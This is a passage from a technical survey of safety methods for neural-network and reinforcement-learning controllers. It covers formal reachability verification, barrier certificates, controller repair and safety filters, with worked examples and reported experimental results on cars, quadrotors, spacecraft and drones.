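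Importance sampling requires the normal probability of each tested condition, but there may be no known formula for that probability in a complicated traffic scene. *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)* (2026) addresses this with a diffusion model that learns scenes and the system's responses together. It also shows that even a perfect model of the responses isn't enough if the search draws scenes at their normal frequency, because dangerous scenes stay as rare as before. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) uses importance sampling to certify a failure probability for a whole set of starting states. Operators need to know where the machine may start and have a limit on how often it will fail from there under the assumed disturbances, and this result comes closer to providing that.

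## Formal verification of the controller together with its plant

A search that finds no failures does not guarantee that none exist, as Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues note in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026). Formal verification tries to prove that no run from a stated set of starting states, under any disturbance within stated bounds, reaches an unsafe state.

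Verification tools compute with whole sets of states, because even a small region contains infinitely many states and no tool can run the controller from each of them.

### Bounds on the network alone

Part of the work concerns only the network. Given a box of inputs, meaning a lower and an upper limit on each measurement, the tool has to find limits on the command. Take the clipped controller with a gain of 2,

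$$u=-1+\mathrm{ReLU}(2x+1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(2x-1),$$

for $x$ between −1 and 1. Its commands range from −1 to 1. Interval arithmetic bounds each unit separately. The first unit lies between 0 and 3 and the second between 0 and 1, so the output lies between −2 and 2. That is twice the true range, because it allows the first unit to be at 3 while the second is at 0, and no state produces that combination.

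CROWN, a widely used method, encloses each ReLU between two straight lines and bounds the output with functions of $x$. With the best choice of lines, it bounds this output between −1.25 and 1.25. Splitting the input range at zero and bounding each half separately gives the exact answer. A mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers, also gives the exact answer. It assigns each ReLU a variable that is 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off, and a solver searches over the combinations. With 200 undecided units there are $2^{200}$ combinations, so the solver must rule out nearly all of them without trying them.

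Limits on the output can settle whether a vehicle always brakes when an obstacle is less than 5 metres ahead, but not whether it brakes in time, which depends on the closed loop over many steps. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) point out in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* that a car may be in a safe state but already travelling too fast for any braking to prevent a later collision.

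### Following the loop forward

A forward reachability tool starts with a box that contains every permitted starting state. It bounds the network's commands over this box, puts the box and the commands through the plant's equations, and encloses the resulting states in a new box. If the new box does not touch the unsafe set, the tool repeats the procedure from there. Each box contains every state the plant could reach at that step, so if no box touches the unsafe set, no run can enter it at any of the steps checked.

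The boxes usually also contain states that the plant can never reach. This over-approximation keeps the proof valid, but it can grow until the proof is useless. For example, if the plant $x_{k+1}=x_k+u_k$ has the controller $u_k=-0.5x_k$ and starts with $x$ between −1 and 1, the first command lies between −0.5 and 0.5. A tool that stores only these two ranges must include the combination of $x=1$ and $u=0.5$, so its next box runs from −1.5 to 1.5. But the controller always gives $u=-0.5$ when $x=1$, and the true range is −0.5 to 0.5. The computed box grows by half at every step while the true range halves, so after ten steps the computed upper limit is about 58 and the true one is about 0.001.

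Steep controllers make this worse. A gain of 1.5 also halves the state's distance from zero at each step, though it flips the sign, so the plant settles equally fast. But the computed box grows by a factor of 2.5 per step and reaches about 9,500 after ten steps. An ordinary return objective does not discourage steepness, so a policy that earns a high return may be very hard to verify.

Boxes cause a further error in plants with more than one state variable. Suppose the plant rotates the state by 45 degrees at each step. The smallest upright square that contains a rotated square has sides $\sqrt2$ times as long. After eight steps the true square is back where it started, but the tool's square has sides 16 times as long. Verification researchers call this the wrapping effect.

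### Keeping track of the dependence

The remedy is to track how each quantity depends on the starting state. If the starting state is $x_0=z$, with $z$ between −1 and 1, then the command is $-0.5z$ and the next state is $z-0.5z=0.5z$, so its exact range is −0.5 to 0.5. After ten steps the state is $0.5^{10}z$.

For several state variables, the same idea gives a zonotope, a set of the form $c+Gz$, where $c$ is a centre, $G$ is a matrix and every entry of $z$ lies between −1 and 1. A rotation changes $G$ but does not enlarge the set, so the wrapping effect disappears in the example. A Taylor model handles nonlinear dynamics by writing the state as a polynomial in $z$ plus an interval that covers the approximation error. The linear bounds from CROWN enclose the network's output in a similar way.

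That leftover interval can bring the problem back. Suppose the network's command can differ from $-0.5x$ by up to 0.01. If a zonotope gives each step's error its own entry in $z$, the limit after ten steps is 0.021. If the tool instead merges the errors into an interval, it no longer tracks that the same errors affect both the state and the command. The interval then grows by half at every step, and the limit is about 1.1. Each separate entry uses memory, so tools must eventually merge some of the errors on long runs.

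*Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (Shen and Chou, 2026) combines Taylor models for the plant with CROWN for the network. Some earlier tools used both methods but converted the Taylor model to a box before each pass through the network, which discarded the dependence on $z$. Shen and Chou force CROWN's upper and lower bounds to have the same slope, so the command is again a linear function of $z$ plus an interval, and the plant's equations can use it directly.

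In their tests on the equations of a quadrotor, a tool that propagated only intervals returned infinitely large sets in up to 95% of cases. Their own tool took about as long and produced much tighter sets. For a swarm of six coupled quadrotors with 72 state variables, it computed 100 steps, or two seconds of flight, in 0.2 seconds on a graphics processor. The computed position ranges were on average 1.37 times as wide as those from 100,000 sampled runs. Sampling can only underestimate the true range, so the actual overestimate was probably smaller.

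Under a neural controller, the computed bounds were looser over longer runs. For a single quadrotor, the computed volume was typically 1.9 times the sampled volume over the original horizon and 18.6 times over a horizon five times as long. These figures exclude the 42% of runs in which the bound became infinite. Splitting the starting box into eight pieces lowered the longer-horizon ratio to 6.2 and the share of infinite bounds to 24%.

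Shen and Chou also use the size of the computed reachable set as a training penalty. Controllers trained this way tracked their targets almost as well as ordinary ones and had much smaller reachable sets. The networks learned from data from a conventional controller, so the experiment does not show how the penalty would affect reinforcement learning.

Another way to keep the dependence is to put several steps into one optimisation problem that uses the same variable for a given state wherever it appears. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) does this with mixed-integer programs. This is more precise than taking one step at a time, but five steps with a network of three 100-unit layers already involve 1,500 ReLUs.

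### Working backwards from the unsafe states

A tool can also work backward from an unsafe set or a goal set and compute which states lead there. For an obstacle, the computed set must include every state from which a collision may happen, so the tool has to over-approximate. For a goal, it must include only states from which the plant arrives whatever the disturbances, so the tool has to under-approximate. Omitting a state that can lead to a collision, or including one from which the plant might miss the goal, would invalidate the proof.

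Akinwande and colleagues analyse most of the horizon forwards and the last few steps backwards. The controller is safe over the whole horizon if the forward sets never touch the obstacle and the last of them contains no state that could reach it in the remaining steps. The backward part is difficult because the relevant states are not known in advance. The tool therefore starts with the whole operating region, computes a box containing all states that can enter the target, and repeats the calculation within that box, where the bounds are tighter. On a model of aircraft attitude with six state variables, this refinement made the backward set about 200 times smaller.

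Combining forward and backward analysis saved time only on some problems. For a simplified car, forward analysis alone took between 19 and 49 minutes to prove both that the car reached its goal and that it avoided an obstacle. The combined method proved both in 9 to 13 minutes. But on an easy cart problem, the backward analysis took more time than it saved, and on the aircraft the two proofs together took up to twice as long as forward analysis alone.

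Hamilton-Jacobi analysis works backwards on a grid of states and needs no boxes around sets. Let $l(x)$ be the distance to the unsafe set, negative inside it, and let $F(x,e)$ be the next state when the sensors have error $e$. With $V_T=l$ at the final step, the method computes

$$V_k(x)=\min\Big(l(x),\ \min_e V_{k+1}\big(F(x,e)\big)\Big)$$

for each earlier step. A positive $V_k(x)$ means that the plant stays safe from $x$ under every permitted error. This is the worst-moment score that Yu and colleagues taught a critic to predict, with the sign reversed, but here it comes from the plant's equations and covers every grid point. In continuous time the recursion becomes a partial differential equation.

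*Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) applies the method to controllers that receive an imperfect estimate of the state. Once the controller is fixed, the estimation error is the only free input, so it can take the place of the disturbance in the method. For a neural controller, CROWN-style bounds give a range of commands at each grid point, and the calculation uses the worst command in that range.

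In one example, a network estimates an aircraft's position on a runway from camera images, and a simple formula uses the estimate to steer. Lin and colleagues measured the network's errors on test images, without verifying the network itself, and asked how large an error the steering could tolerate. They proved that the aircraft would stay on the runway for 20 seconds if the errors stayed within limits that covered 99.68% of those measured. With limits that covered 99.7%, the proof failed for the original steering gains but succeeded for others. If the camera takes 200 images in those 20 seconds and their errors are independent, there is a 47% chance that at least one falls outside the 99.68% limits, although a single bad estimate need not cause a failure.

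In another example, a lunar rover drives in the dark, and its position error grows until the rover switches on its headlights. For a version with a predictive controller, Lin and colleagues also ran 10,000 simulations with random errors from every grid point, but these missed many of the unsafe states that the analysis found. The analysis also gave the longest time the rover could safely drive before switching on its headlights.

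They then compared their method with NNV, an established tool that propagates sets, on a simpler rover problem. NNV's unsafe region was 1.9 times as large as theirs over half a second and 3.2 times as large over 2.5 seconds, as expected if errors compound. The grid method also has errors because its solver only approximates the differential equation, so a strict proof would need a bound on the numerical error. The grid also limits the method to small plants. With 101 points per axis, a quadrotor's twelve state variables would need about $10^{24}$ points.

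### Certificates that cover every step at once

A certificate replaces the calculation over many steps with a condition on a single step. For the plant $x_{k+1}=0.5x_k$, the function $V=x^2$ falls to a quarter of its value at every step. This proves that the plant settles at zero, and the proof covers any number of steps. A function like $V$, which is positive away from the target and always decreases, is called a Lyapunov function. If the command can be wrong by up to 0.01, $V$ still decreases wherever $|x|$ exceeds 0.02, so the plant settles into the range $|x|\le 0.02$.

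For safety, the certificate is a barrier function. Suppose a car follows another that drives at constant speed. Let $p$ be the gap, $v$ the speed at which the gap is closing, $b$ the braking that the network commands, and $B$ the strongest braking available. Stopping the approach takes a distance of $v^2/2B$, so a natural barrier function is

$$h=p-\frac{v^2}{2B}.$$

While the gap is closing, the usual barrier condition $\dot h+\alpha h\ge0$ works out to

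$$b\ \ge\ B\left(1-\frac{\alpha h}{v}\right).$$

With $B=5$ m/s², $\alpha=1$ and a closing speed of 10 m/s, the network must brake at 4 m/s² or more when the gap is 12 metres, and at the full 5 m/s² when it is 10 metres. If the condition holds at every state with $h\ge0$, a car that starts in such a state never hits the car in front.

To prove this for a network, a solver looks for a state with $h\ge0$ where the braking is too weak. If it proves that no such state exists, the car is safe indefinitely. If it finds one, that state is a counterexample, which can be added to the training data before the next attempt. A network whose output ends in a tanh fails this check at $h=0$, because a tanh approaches full braking but never reaches it. The designer therefore has to assume slightly weaker brakes in the certificate.

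Few plants have a barrier function as simple as this one, so researchers often train a second network as the certificate. The solver then has to check the plant, the controller and the certificate together. Akinwande and colleagues note that certificates are often hard to compute. Lin and colleagues add that a barrier function robust to sensor error may not exist if the error bound is too large. Failure to find a certificate does not show that the controller is unsafe. A safety filter can also use the same inequality while the machine is running to correct commands that would violate it.

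### What the tools have handled

The table gives the size of recent problems. For the plants of Akinwande and colleagues, the time is how long the combined method took to prove that the controller avoids the obstacle. The time for the spacecraft includes repairs to the controller.

| Plant | State variables | Controller | Training | Horizon | Run time | Study |
|---|---:|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart | 4 | 3 layers of 50–200 units | Imitation of MPC | 20 steps (2 s) | 6–9 s | Akinwande and colleagues |
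| Car | 4 | 1 layer of 250–1,000 units | Imitation of MPC | 50 steps (10 s) | 4–7 min | Akinwande and colleagues |
| Aircraft attitude | 6 | 3 layers of 32–128 units | Imitation of MPC | 10 steps (1 s) | 58–70 min | Akinwande and colleagues |
| Taxiing aircraft | 3 | Formula with two gains | None | 20 s | Up to 2 s | Lin and colleagues |
| Rover | 3 | 2 layers of 128 units | Imitation of MPC | Up to 2.5 s | About 27 s | Lin and colleagues |
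| Docking spacecraft | 4 | Boolean circuit | PPO | Over 850 steps, until docked | 15–65 min | Kresse and colleagues |

Only the spacecraft's controllers were trained by reinforcement learning, and they are not MLPs, so none of the proofs in the table covers an MLP trained by reinforcement learning. The spacecraft's controllers are circuits of small lookup tables that round each measurement before using it, so the command is constant within each cell of a grid over the state space. A verification tool can look up the exact command for each cell instead of bounding a network's output, which removes one of the main sources of over-approximation. A car controller that Kresse and colleagues trained with TD3 has the same form.

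The docking problem comes from ARCH-COMP, an annual competition for verification tools that has a category for plants with neural controllers. According to Kresse and colleagues, no entry in 2025 could certify the benchmark's network for the full set of starting states, although the task covered only 40 steps. The same network had no failures in 1,000 simulated runs from those states. Kresse and colleagues' own proofs covered a larger starting region and the whole run until the spacecraft docked, which suggests that choosing a controller that is easy to analyse can help at least as much as improving the tool.

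### What a proof covers

A proof applies only to its stated starting set, which can be tiny. In the car problem of Akinwande and colleagues, the starting positions form a square 0.05 units wide in an arena 24 units wide, and the starting headings span 0.01 radians. Covering a square one unit wide and every heading would take about 250,000 boxes of this size and, at 260 seconds each, about two years on their processor. Larger boxes would reduce the number but loosen the bounds.

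The proof also holds only for the plant as modelled. This car moves in steps of 0.2 seconds, and the tool checks for collisions only at the end of each step. At its starting speed the car covers 0.3 units per step, and the obstacle is 0.4 units wide, so a real car could clip a corner between two checks. Kresse and colleagues avoid this by also bounding every state the plant passes through between control updates. An engineer can allow for errors in the model by adding a bounded disturbance, but this makes the reachable sets larger. If the model is itself a trained network, as in some of Shen and Chou's experiments, the guarantee holds only for that network. Shen and Chou suggest adding a calibrated limit on the model's error, but a limit estimated from samples would make the guarantee statistical.

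Many proofs also stop at a fixed horizon. A proof for ten steps does not cover the eleventh unless the reachable set at some step lies entirely within the set at the previous step. In that case the plant can never leave the earlier set, and the proof holds for all time. In the example with $u=-0.5x$, a tool that tracks the dependence of $u$ on $x$ can establish this after one step, because the range from −0.5 to 0.5 lies within the range from −1 to 1, whereas a tool that treats $x$ and $u$ as independent never can.

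A tool returns "unknown" when it cannot complete a proof. The controller may be unsafe, the bounds may be too loose, or the solver may have run out of time. For example, the TD3 car controller had no failures in 1,000 simulated runs, but its computed reachable set touched an obstacle at the third step. Kresse and colleagues could not tell whether sampling had missed a rare failure or the bounds were too loose. Better tools cannot eliminate "unknown" verdicts altogether, because no algorithm can decide exact reachability for every system in a sufficiently general class.

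### Repairing a controller that fails

After an "unknown" verdict, an engineer can change the controller until the proof succeeds. Changing only the last command before the violation is often too late, because the plant may already be in a state where no command can prevent the violation.

ReachECO, the repair method of Kresse and colleagues, works backwards from a failure. Forward analysis runs until it reaches a box of states whose next step it cannot prove safe. The method then tries other commands for that box. If none leads to safety, it goes back one step and looks for commands that keep the plant safe for one step longer. It keeps stepping back until it finds a solution or reaches the start. Different failures can require different commands in the same grid cell, so a solver chooses one command per cell that satisfies all the requirements and, where possible, stays close to the original.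 Forward analysis then checks the changed controller.

Kresse and colleagues prove that any controller the method returns is safe in the model and that the method always stops. It also always finds a repair if one exists among the commands it tries, provided the bounds are tight enough to prove that repair safe and the solver does not run out of time.

Of the three docking policies, one had failed in about a quarter of simulated runs from the starting set, and ReachECO fixed it by changing 3,309 cells, less than 0.001% of the total. Another had no failures in simulation but still needed changes in five cells, and the third passed unchanged. The TD3 car controller passed after changes to 39 cells, which took 42 seconds. Simulated runs almost never visited some of those cells.

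On the car-following problem, ReachECO repaired all five controllers and proved them safe for an unlimited time. This took about 19 seconds when only collisions were specified as unsafe and full braking was the only repair tried, and 2 seconds when ReachECO was given the exact set of states from which a collision is unavoidable. The repairs also raised the average reward from 2,434 to 3,861.

Retraining was less reliable. Kresse and colleagues continued training with a formal safety requirement in the objective. After 200,000 additional steps, none of the ReLU networks was safe in every simulated run, and some had lost much of their reward. Supervised fine-tuning on failures found by a verifier did lead to safety proofs for ReLU networks, but it took about half an hour on average, needed the exact set of doomed states, and changed almost half of the commands. Adding small patches to a ReLU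 network changed only 1.2% of its commands, but the verifier did not support the patched architecture and so could not prove it safe.

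## Networks and filters that enforce constraints by construction

An engineer can build a constraint into a controller instead of checking for it after training. The constraint then holds for every setting of the weights, including the random weights at the start of training. For example, a tanh on the output limits the size of the command. Constraints on the plant's state are harder to build in because they require predicting what each command will do.

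### Filtering one command

A safety filter sits between the policy and the motors. It leaves a safe command unchanged and replaces an unsafe one with the nearest safe command. Many filters use a barrier function to decide which commands are safe. Take the plant $x_{k+1}=x_k+0.1u_k$ with the limit $x\le1$. The margin is $1-x$, and suppose the filter allows it to shrink by at most half in one step:

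$$1-(x+0.1u)\ \ge\ 0.5\,(1-x)\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad u\le 5(1-x).$$

At $x=0.9$, the largest permitted command is 0.5. If the policy outputs 2, which would move the plant to 1.1, the filter cuts the command to 0.5 and the plant moves to 0.95. At the next step, the largest permitted command is 0.25. The plant can approach 1 but never passes it, whatever the policy outputs.

The designer chooses how fast the margin may shrink. If it may vanish in one step, the rule becomes $u\le10(1-x)$ and the plant can reach the limit in that step. If it may shrink by at most a tenth per step, the rule is $u\le1-x$, and the filter cuts a command of 2 even at $x=0$, far from the limit.

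With several commands, the filter looks for the permitted command closest to the policy's output. The barrier condition is linear in the command for control-affine plants, whose equations contain the command only linearly, so the search is a small quadratic program. With a single constraint $a^\top u\le b$, the answer is a formula:

$$u=\pi(x)-\max\!\left(0,\ \frac{a^\top\pi(x)-b}{a^\top a}\right)a .$$

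Dalal and colleagues used a formula of this kind in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (2018), an early design for reinforcement learning. They learned a linear model of how the command changes each safety measurement, assumed that at most one constraint needs correcting at a time, and attached the correction to the policy network as a "safety layer". In *POLICEd RL* (2024), Bouvier, Nagpal and Mehr object that such layers need a precise model of the robot, which is rarely available in reinforcement learning. They add that the 2018 work handled inertia only experimentally, by using a larger margin.

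### Why the next step is not enough

Inertia is a serious problem for any filter that looks one step ahead. Suppose a car travels at 3 metres a second, 1 metre from a wall, with brakes that can slow it by 4 m/s². Stopping takes

$$\frac{v^2}{2B}=\frac{3^2}{2\times4}=1.125\ \text{metres},$$

so the car will hit the wall even if it brakes fully from now on. Yet a filter that checks only the next position, ten times a second, finds nothing wrong. If the car coasts, the next three positions are 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1 metres from the wall, all of them permitted. At the fourth check, even full braking moves the car another 0.28 metres, and no permitted command is left.

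Bouvier and colleagues describe the difficulty in terms of a constraint's relative degree, the number of times one must differentiate the constraint before the command appears. A position limit has relative degree 1 for a robot that takes speed commands and 2 for one that takes acceleration commands. The controller has to react earlier when the relative degree is higher.

The filter therefore has to keep the car in a control-invariant set, which here consists of all states in which the distance to the wall is at least $v^2/8$. At 1 metre, this allows speeds up to about 2.83 metres a second. Full braking from any state in the set keeps the car in it, so the filter always has a permitted command. For most plants, however, nobody has a formula for such a set.

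### A buffer built into the weights

Bouvier and colleagues avoid the problem by considering only limits of relative degree 1. They define a buffer of states just inside the limit and train the policy so that the plant never moves towards the limit while in the buffer.

Checking this at every state in the buffer would be hard for a general network. The method therefore uses an existing training procedure that forces a ReLU network to be affine throughout a chosen region with flat sides. An affine function on such a region takes its largest and smallest values at the corners, so if the plant is also affine there, checking the corners is enough.

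The plant need not be exactly affine. Suppose its speed towards the limit differs from that of an affine plant by at most $\varepsilon$ everywhere in the buffer. If the plant's measured speed away from the limit is at least $2\varepsilon$ at every corner, the affine plant moves away at $\varepsilon$ or more at every corner, and so everywhere in the buffer. The real plant therefore never moves towards the limit inside the buffer.

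This requires a deterministic simulator that returns the next state and an estimate of $\varepsilon$, but no equations for the plant. After training, the controller is an ordinary MLP and needs no filter. The construction guarantees that the policy is affine in the buffer, but the policy must learn to push the plant back, so the safety guarantee holds only if training converges. The number of corners in a box-shaped buffer also doubles with each state variable, reaching 4,096 with twelve. Bouvier and colleagues tested the method on a simulated pendulum and a seven-joint robot arm, and report that on the arm it beat the alternatives in both constraint satisfaction and reward.

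### Backup controllers

Acceleration commands need a different approach, in which a backup controller defines a control-invariant set without a formula. For the car, the backup could brake fully until the car stops, since a car is safe while it stays still. Before each step, the filter simulates the backup from the state that the policy's command would produce. Suppose the car is travelling at 2 metres a second and can stop in 0.5 metres. If the policy commands it to coast for a tenth of a second when it is 1 metre from the wall, 0.8 metres would remain, so the filter accepts the command. At 0.6 metres, coasting would leave only 0.4, so the filter rejects the command and brakes.

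Model predictive shielding works in this way and switches fully to the backup whenever the test fails. Backup barrier functions make smaller corrections. They calculate how the present command would change the safety margin at each moment of the simulated backup run, and exclude commands that would shrink any of these margins too quickly. For a control-affine plant, these conditions are again linear in the command. The backup's command always satisfies them, so the filter has a solution within the actuators' limits from any state in the set.

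The better the backup, the more states the filter lets the policy visit. With a backup that brakes at only 1 m/s², the car would need 4.5 metres to stop from 3 m/s, and the filter would forbid many safe states. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* therefore trains the backup itself by reinforcement learning, in a method called PS2-RL.

PS2-RL starts from a small base set around a steady operating point, and a linear controller provably keeps the plant inside this set. For a car in a lane, the operating point is driving straight along the middle at 5 metres a second. A network then learns to bring the plant into the base set from further away. Its reward is $\beta^N$, with $\beta<1$, if the plant arrives after $N$ steps without breaking a limit, and zero if it breaks one first, so faster arrival gives a higher reward.

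The backup network needs no verification because the filter simulates it at every step and treats a state as safe only if the simulated run reaches its target in time. A badly trained backup network therefore shrinks the set of states treated as safe but does not add unsafe states to it.

In a second phase, SAC trains the policy on the actual task with the filter attached as its last layer, a projection layer. The filter needs either deterministic equations for the plant or a simulator that can supply derivatives.

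The tests used target paths that leave the safe region, so every safe policy has some tracking error. A car had to follow a wave that swung 2.5 metres to either side in a lane that allowed only 1.8, and a quadrotor had to fly a vertical loop whose top was half a metre above a 3-metre ceiling. Each row of the table covers ten trained policies, with 1,000 runs per policy. CPO is another method that works with a cost budget, and CBF-RL trains with an ordinary barrier filter that stays on after training.

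| Method | Lane: sideways error (m) | Lane: safe runs | Loop: position error (m) | Loop: safe runs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| SAC, light penalty | 0.53 | 1.8% | 1.00 | 47.3% |
| SAC, heavy penalty | 1.11 | 100% | 1.14 | 99.9% |
| SAC with a multiplier | 0.52 | 30.0% | 1.94 | 58.6% |
| CPO | 2.51 | 64.2% | 10.62 | 70.0% |
| CBF-RL | 1.75 | 100% | 3.71 | 100% |
| Model predictive shielding | 0.68 | 97.8% | 1.99 | 100% |
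| PS2-RL, hand-designed backup | 0.97 | 100% | 1.34 | 100% |
| PS2-RL, learned backup | 0.53 | 100% | 0.59 | 100% |

The learned backup cut the error by 45% in the lane and 56% in the loop because it could recover the plant from more states. For the quadrotor, the learned backup recovered from 84% of the tested states, compared with 60% for the hand-designed backup. Among the tested states near the ceiling, the rates were 69% and 36%. CBF-RL did poorly on the loop because its barrier condition could adjust the quadrotor's thrust but not its rotation. The paper attributes the failures of model predictive shielding in the lane to rapid switching between the policy and the backup.

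SAC with a heavy penalty was the strongest alternative to PS2-RL. It had no guarantee of satisfying the constraints, but it stayed in the lane in all 10,000 runs and exceeded the ceiling by at most 4 millimetres. The trade-off was about twice the error of PS2-RL on both tasks.

The filter requires a lot of computation. On a data-centre graphics processor, each quadrotor command took 0.62 milliseconds and involved 110 constraints. Adding two side walls raised these figures to 0.82 milliseconds and 312 constraints.

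### Safe commands that lie in separate regions

The projection layer in PS2-RL requires the safe commands to form a convex set, meaning that any command between two safe commands is also safe. An obstacle in the middle of the road breaks this requirement, because the safe sideways speeds may be those below −0.3 and those above 0.3, with none in between.

*ShardNet* (Chung and Kousik, 2026) handles such cases for plants with piecewise affine equations. It starts from a control-invariant set made of polyhedra, which are regions with flat sides, and computes exactly which combinations of state and command keep the plant in this set. For a given state, this yields a list of polyhedra of safe commands. A classifier network estimates which polyhedron is closest to the policy's output, and a projection moves the output there. In the road example, an output of 0.1 becomes 0.3 and −0.1 becomes −0.3.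 An ordinary MLP cannot make this jump because it is continuous. A poor classifier may pick a more distant polyhedron, but the command is still safe.

The test plant had a position, a velocity and one acceleration command. A policy with three hidden units had to imitate a linear controller as closely as possible without leaving a non-convex safe set. Ordinary training produced a policy that matched the linear controller almost perfectly but often left the set. An earlier method that repairs a trained network made the policy safe, but with a loss of 0.8. ShardNet was safe throughout training and reached a loss of 0.3. The lower loss is expected, since training no longer has to trade imitation against safety.

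### Filters that need no solver

A quadratic program takes time in every control cycle, and someone has to choose how fast the margin may shrink. *Learning Safe-by-Design Neural Network Controllers* (Zhao, Lee and colleagues, 2026) addresses both problems. When the network's output breaks a constraint, the method calculates one candidate correction on the boundary of each constraint. It also calculates one for each group of as many constraints as there are commands, at the point where their boundaries meet. It discards the candidates that break a constraint and uses the remaining one closest to the original output. With ten constraints and three commands, there are 10 candidates on single boundaries and 120 where three boundaries meet, for a total of 130.

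A trained network also sets how fast the margin may shrink at each state. The limit is the network's output multiplied by the margin, which is zero at the edge of the safe set, so the margin cannot shrink there. The designer must supply a valid barrier function, and the proof assumes that some permitted command always exists at the learned rate.

In simulation, a point had to reach a goal past three obstacles. Each filter was scored by how far its commands departed from those of an unsafe controller that heads straight for the goal, with lower scores being better. An ordinary filter scored 1,095 with a slow fixed rate and 379 with a fast one. The learned rate averaged 226 over five training runs, with a standard deviation of 95. The faster fixed rate therefore achieved most of the learned rate's improvement over the slow filter. The candidate method took 15% to 22% less computing time than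 the filters that used a solver. It also kept a simulated aircraft with seven state variables and three commands inside its permitted airspace. The networks in both tests learned to imitate existing controllers, not to maximise a reward.

Findeisen, Hirt and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing Ellipsoidal Constraints in Neural Networks with a Polynomial Safety Layer*, designed a layer that is small enough for a microcontroller. It requires the safe commands to form an ellipsoid

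$$g(u)=(u-v)^\top M(u-v)\le1$$

with centre $v$. The layer starts at the centre and repeats the step

$$u\ \leftarrow\ u-\gamma\Big[(u-u_{\mathrm{NN}})+2m\,g(u)^{k-1}M(u-v)\Big].$$

The first term in the bracket moves the command towards the network's output $u_{\mathrm{NN}}$, and the second holds it back. With $k>1$, the second term is weak near the centre and strong near the edge. A rule for choosing $m$ and $\gamma$ ensures that no step leaves the ellipsoid. For example, suppose the safe commands run from −1 to 1 and the network outputs 2. For $k=1$, the rule gives $m=\gamma=0.5$, and the first step goes from 0 to 1, the exact answer. For an elongated ellipsoid, the layer only gets closer to the answer with each step.

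Every step ends inside the ellipsoid, so the designer can fix the number of steps in advance. An approximation from outside might still be unsafe when time runs out. The average distance from the nearest safe command was 1.4 m/s² after one step and about 0.1 m/s² after ten. Progress was much slower for outputs far outside the ellipsoid, even over 100 steps.

The method was tested on a simulated drone in narrow mazes. A planner with a map covered the route with overlapping cells. Each cell was an ellipsoid in position and velocity that the drone could always stay inside. The policy was an MLP with two hidden layers of 64 tanh units, trained to imitate a predictive controller. Compiled for a microcontroller, the policy and its safety layer used about 36 kilobytes of program memory and less than 5 kilobytes of working memory. On a laptop processor, computing a command took 22 microseconds, compared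 with about 800 for the predictive controller.

### Adding the filter before or after training

The simplest way to use a filter is to attach it to a trained policy. This leaves training unchanged, and the guarantee does not depend on how good the policy is. However, the filter reduces return because it blocks behaviour that the policy was trained to produce.

*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* compared training through the filter with adding it afterwards on the quadrotor loop. The comparison used the best of ten policies trained through the filter and the unconstrained policy from which its training had started, both running with the same filter. Neither ever broke the ceiling, but the policy trained through the filter had a position error of 0.50 metres, 45% lower than the other's. The paper describes filtering afterwards as 41% to 45% worse, but those percentages are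 reductions from the larger errors. Relative to the smaller errors, filtering afterwards was 69% to 82% worse. The comparison is biased towards training through the filter, because it used the best of ten runs and that policy had also trained for longer.

Findeisen and colleagues found no consistent advantage. The table shows how many of 108 flights reached the goal.

| Training examples | Trained with filter, filter on | Trained with filter, filter off | Trained without filter, filter added | Trained without filter, no filter |
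|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10,000 | 102 | 78 | 60 | 90 |
| 20,000 | 90 | 54 | 102 | 90 |
| About 83,000 | 96 | 72 | 102 | 102 |

With the smallest training set, adding the filter after training reduced arrivals from 90 to 60, and training with the filter avoided this loss. With more data, adding it after training did slightly better than training with it. The flights came from six mazes and three training runs, so differences of 6 or 12 flights are weak evidence. These policies learned by imitating a controller that already obeyed the constraints, while SAC in the quadrotor experiment started from a policy that ignored them. This difference probably explains why training through the filter mattered more for the quadrotor.

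Training through a filter changes the gradients. In the one-variable example at $x=0.9$, the filter changes outputs of 1 and 2 to 0.5. A small change in either output has no effect on the plant, so the gradient is zero and gives the network no signal to output less. With several commands and one active constraint, only the part of the gradient that points across the boundary disappears, and the policy can still learn to move along the boundary. Findeisen and colleagues restored the missing signal by also comparing the unfiltered output with the expert's command, at a tenth of the weight given to the filtered output. Reinforcement learning has no expert command, so CBF-RL adds a reward term that penalises outputs the filter has to change.

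A policy trained with a filter can also come to depend on it. When the researchers switched off the filter layer of the trained PS2-RL policy, the quadrotor flew above the ceiling in all 1,000 runs, by 0.49 metres on average. The target loop rises 0.5 metres above the ceiling, so the network had apparently learned to follow the loop and rely on the filter to keep the quadrotor below the ceiling. In the drone experiment, switching off the filter reduced arrivals by 24 to 36 for the policies trained with it and led to six collisions with walls. Such a controller therefore needs its filter permanently, and engineers have to plan for the filter's failure.

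One clear benefit of filtering during training is that the bad commands the policy tries while exploring never reach the plant. At the start of training, every unfiltered drone flight hit a wall, while the filtered flights avoided the walls but never reached the goal. Findeisen and colleagues also kept training some policies in simulated flight. About two thirds of the filtered policy's outputs were unsafe, but every command that reached the drone satisfied the constraint to within numerical precision.

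### Wrong models and wrong measurements

A filter's guarantee, like a formal proof, covers only the plant as modelled. The filter in the one-variable example is designed for a plant that moves by 0.1 in response to a command of 1. If the true figure is 0.15, the margin can shrink to a quarter of its previous size in one step, instead of a half. The plant stays safe for any figure up to 0.2. At 0.25, the permitted command of 0.5 at $x=0.9$ takes the plant to 1.025, past the limit of 1.

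The filter has no such tolerance for a steady disturbance. If wind pushes the plant an extra 0.02 towards the limit at every step, the plant can settle at 1.04. If the sensor reads 0.05 too low, it can settle at 1.05. A backup controller has the same weakness. A car that brakes at 4 m/s² can stop from 2.8 m/s within 1 m. If a wet road reduces the braking to 3 m/s², the car needs 1.31 m, but the filter still classifies the state as safe.

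The usual reply is to add a robust margin. The rule

$$u\le5(1-x)-0.2$$

cancels any push of up to 0.02 per step. In calm conditions, it stops the plant at 0.96 instead of 1, so the plant loses some of its permitted range. The designer also has to know the largest possible push. Bouvier and colleagues include a margin of this kind through $\varepsilon$, but they estimate it numerically, and an estimate from samples can miss the states where the plant is least affine.

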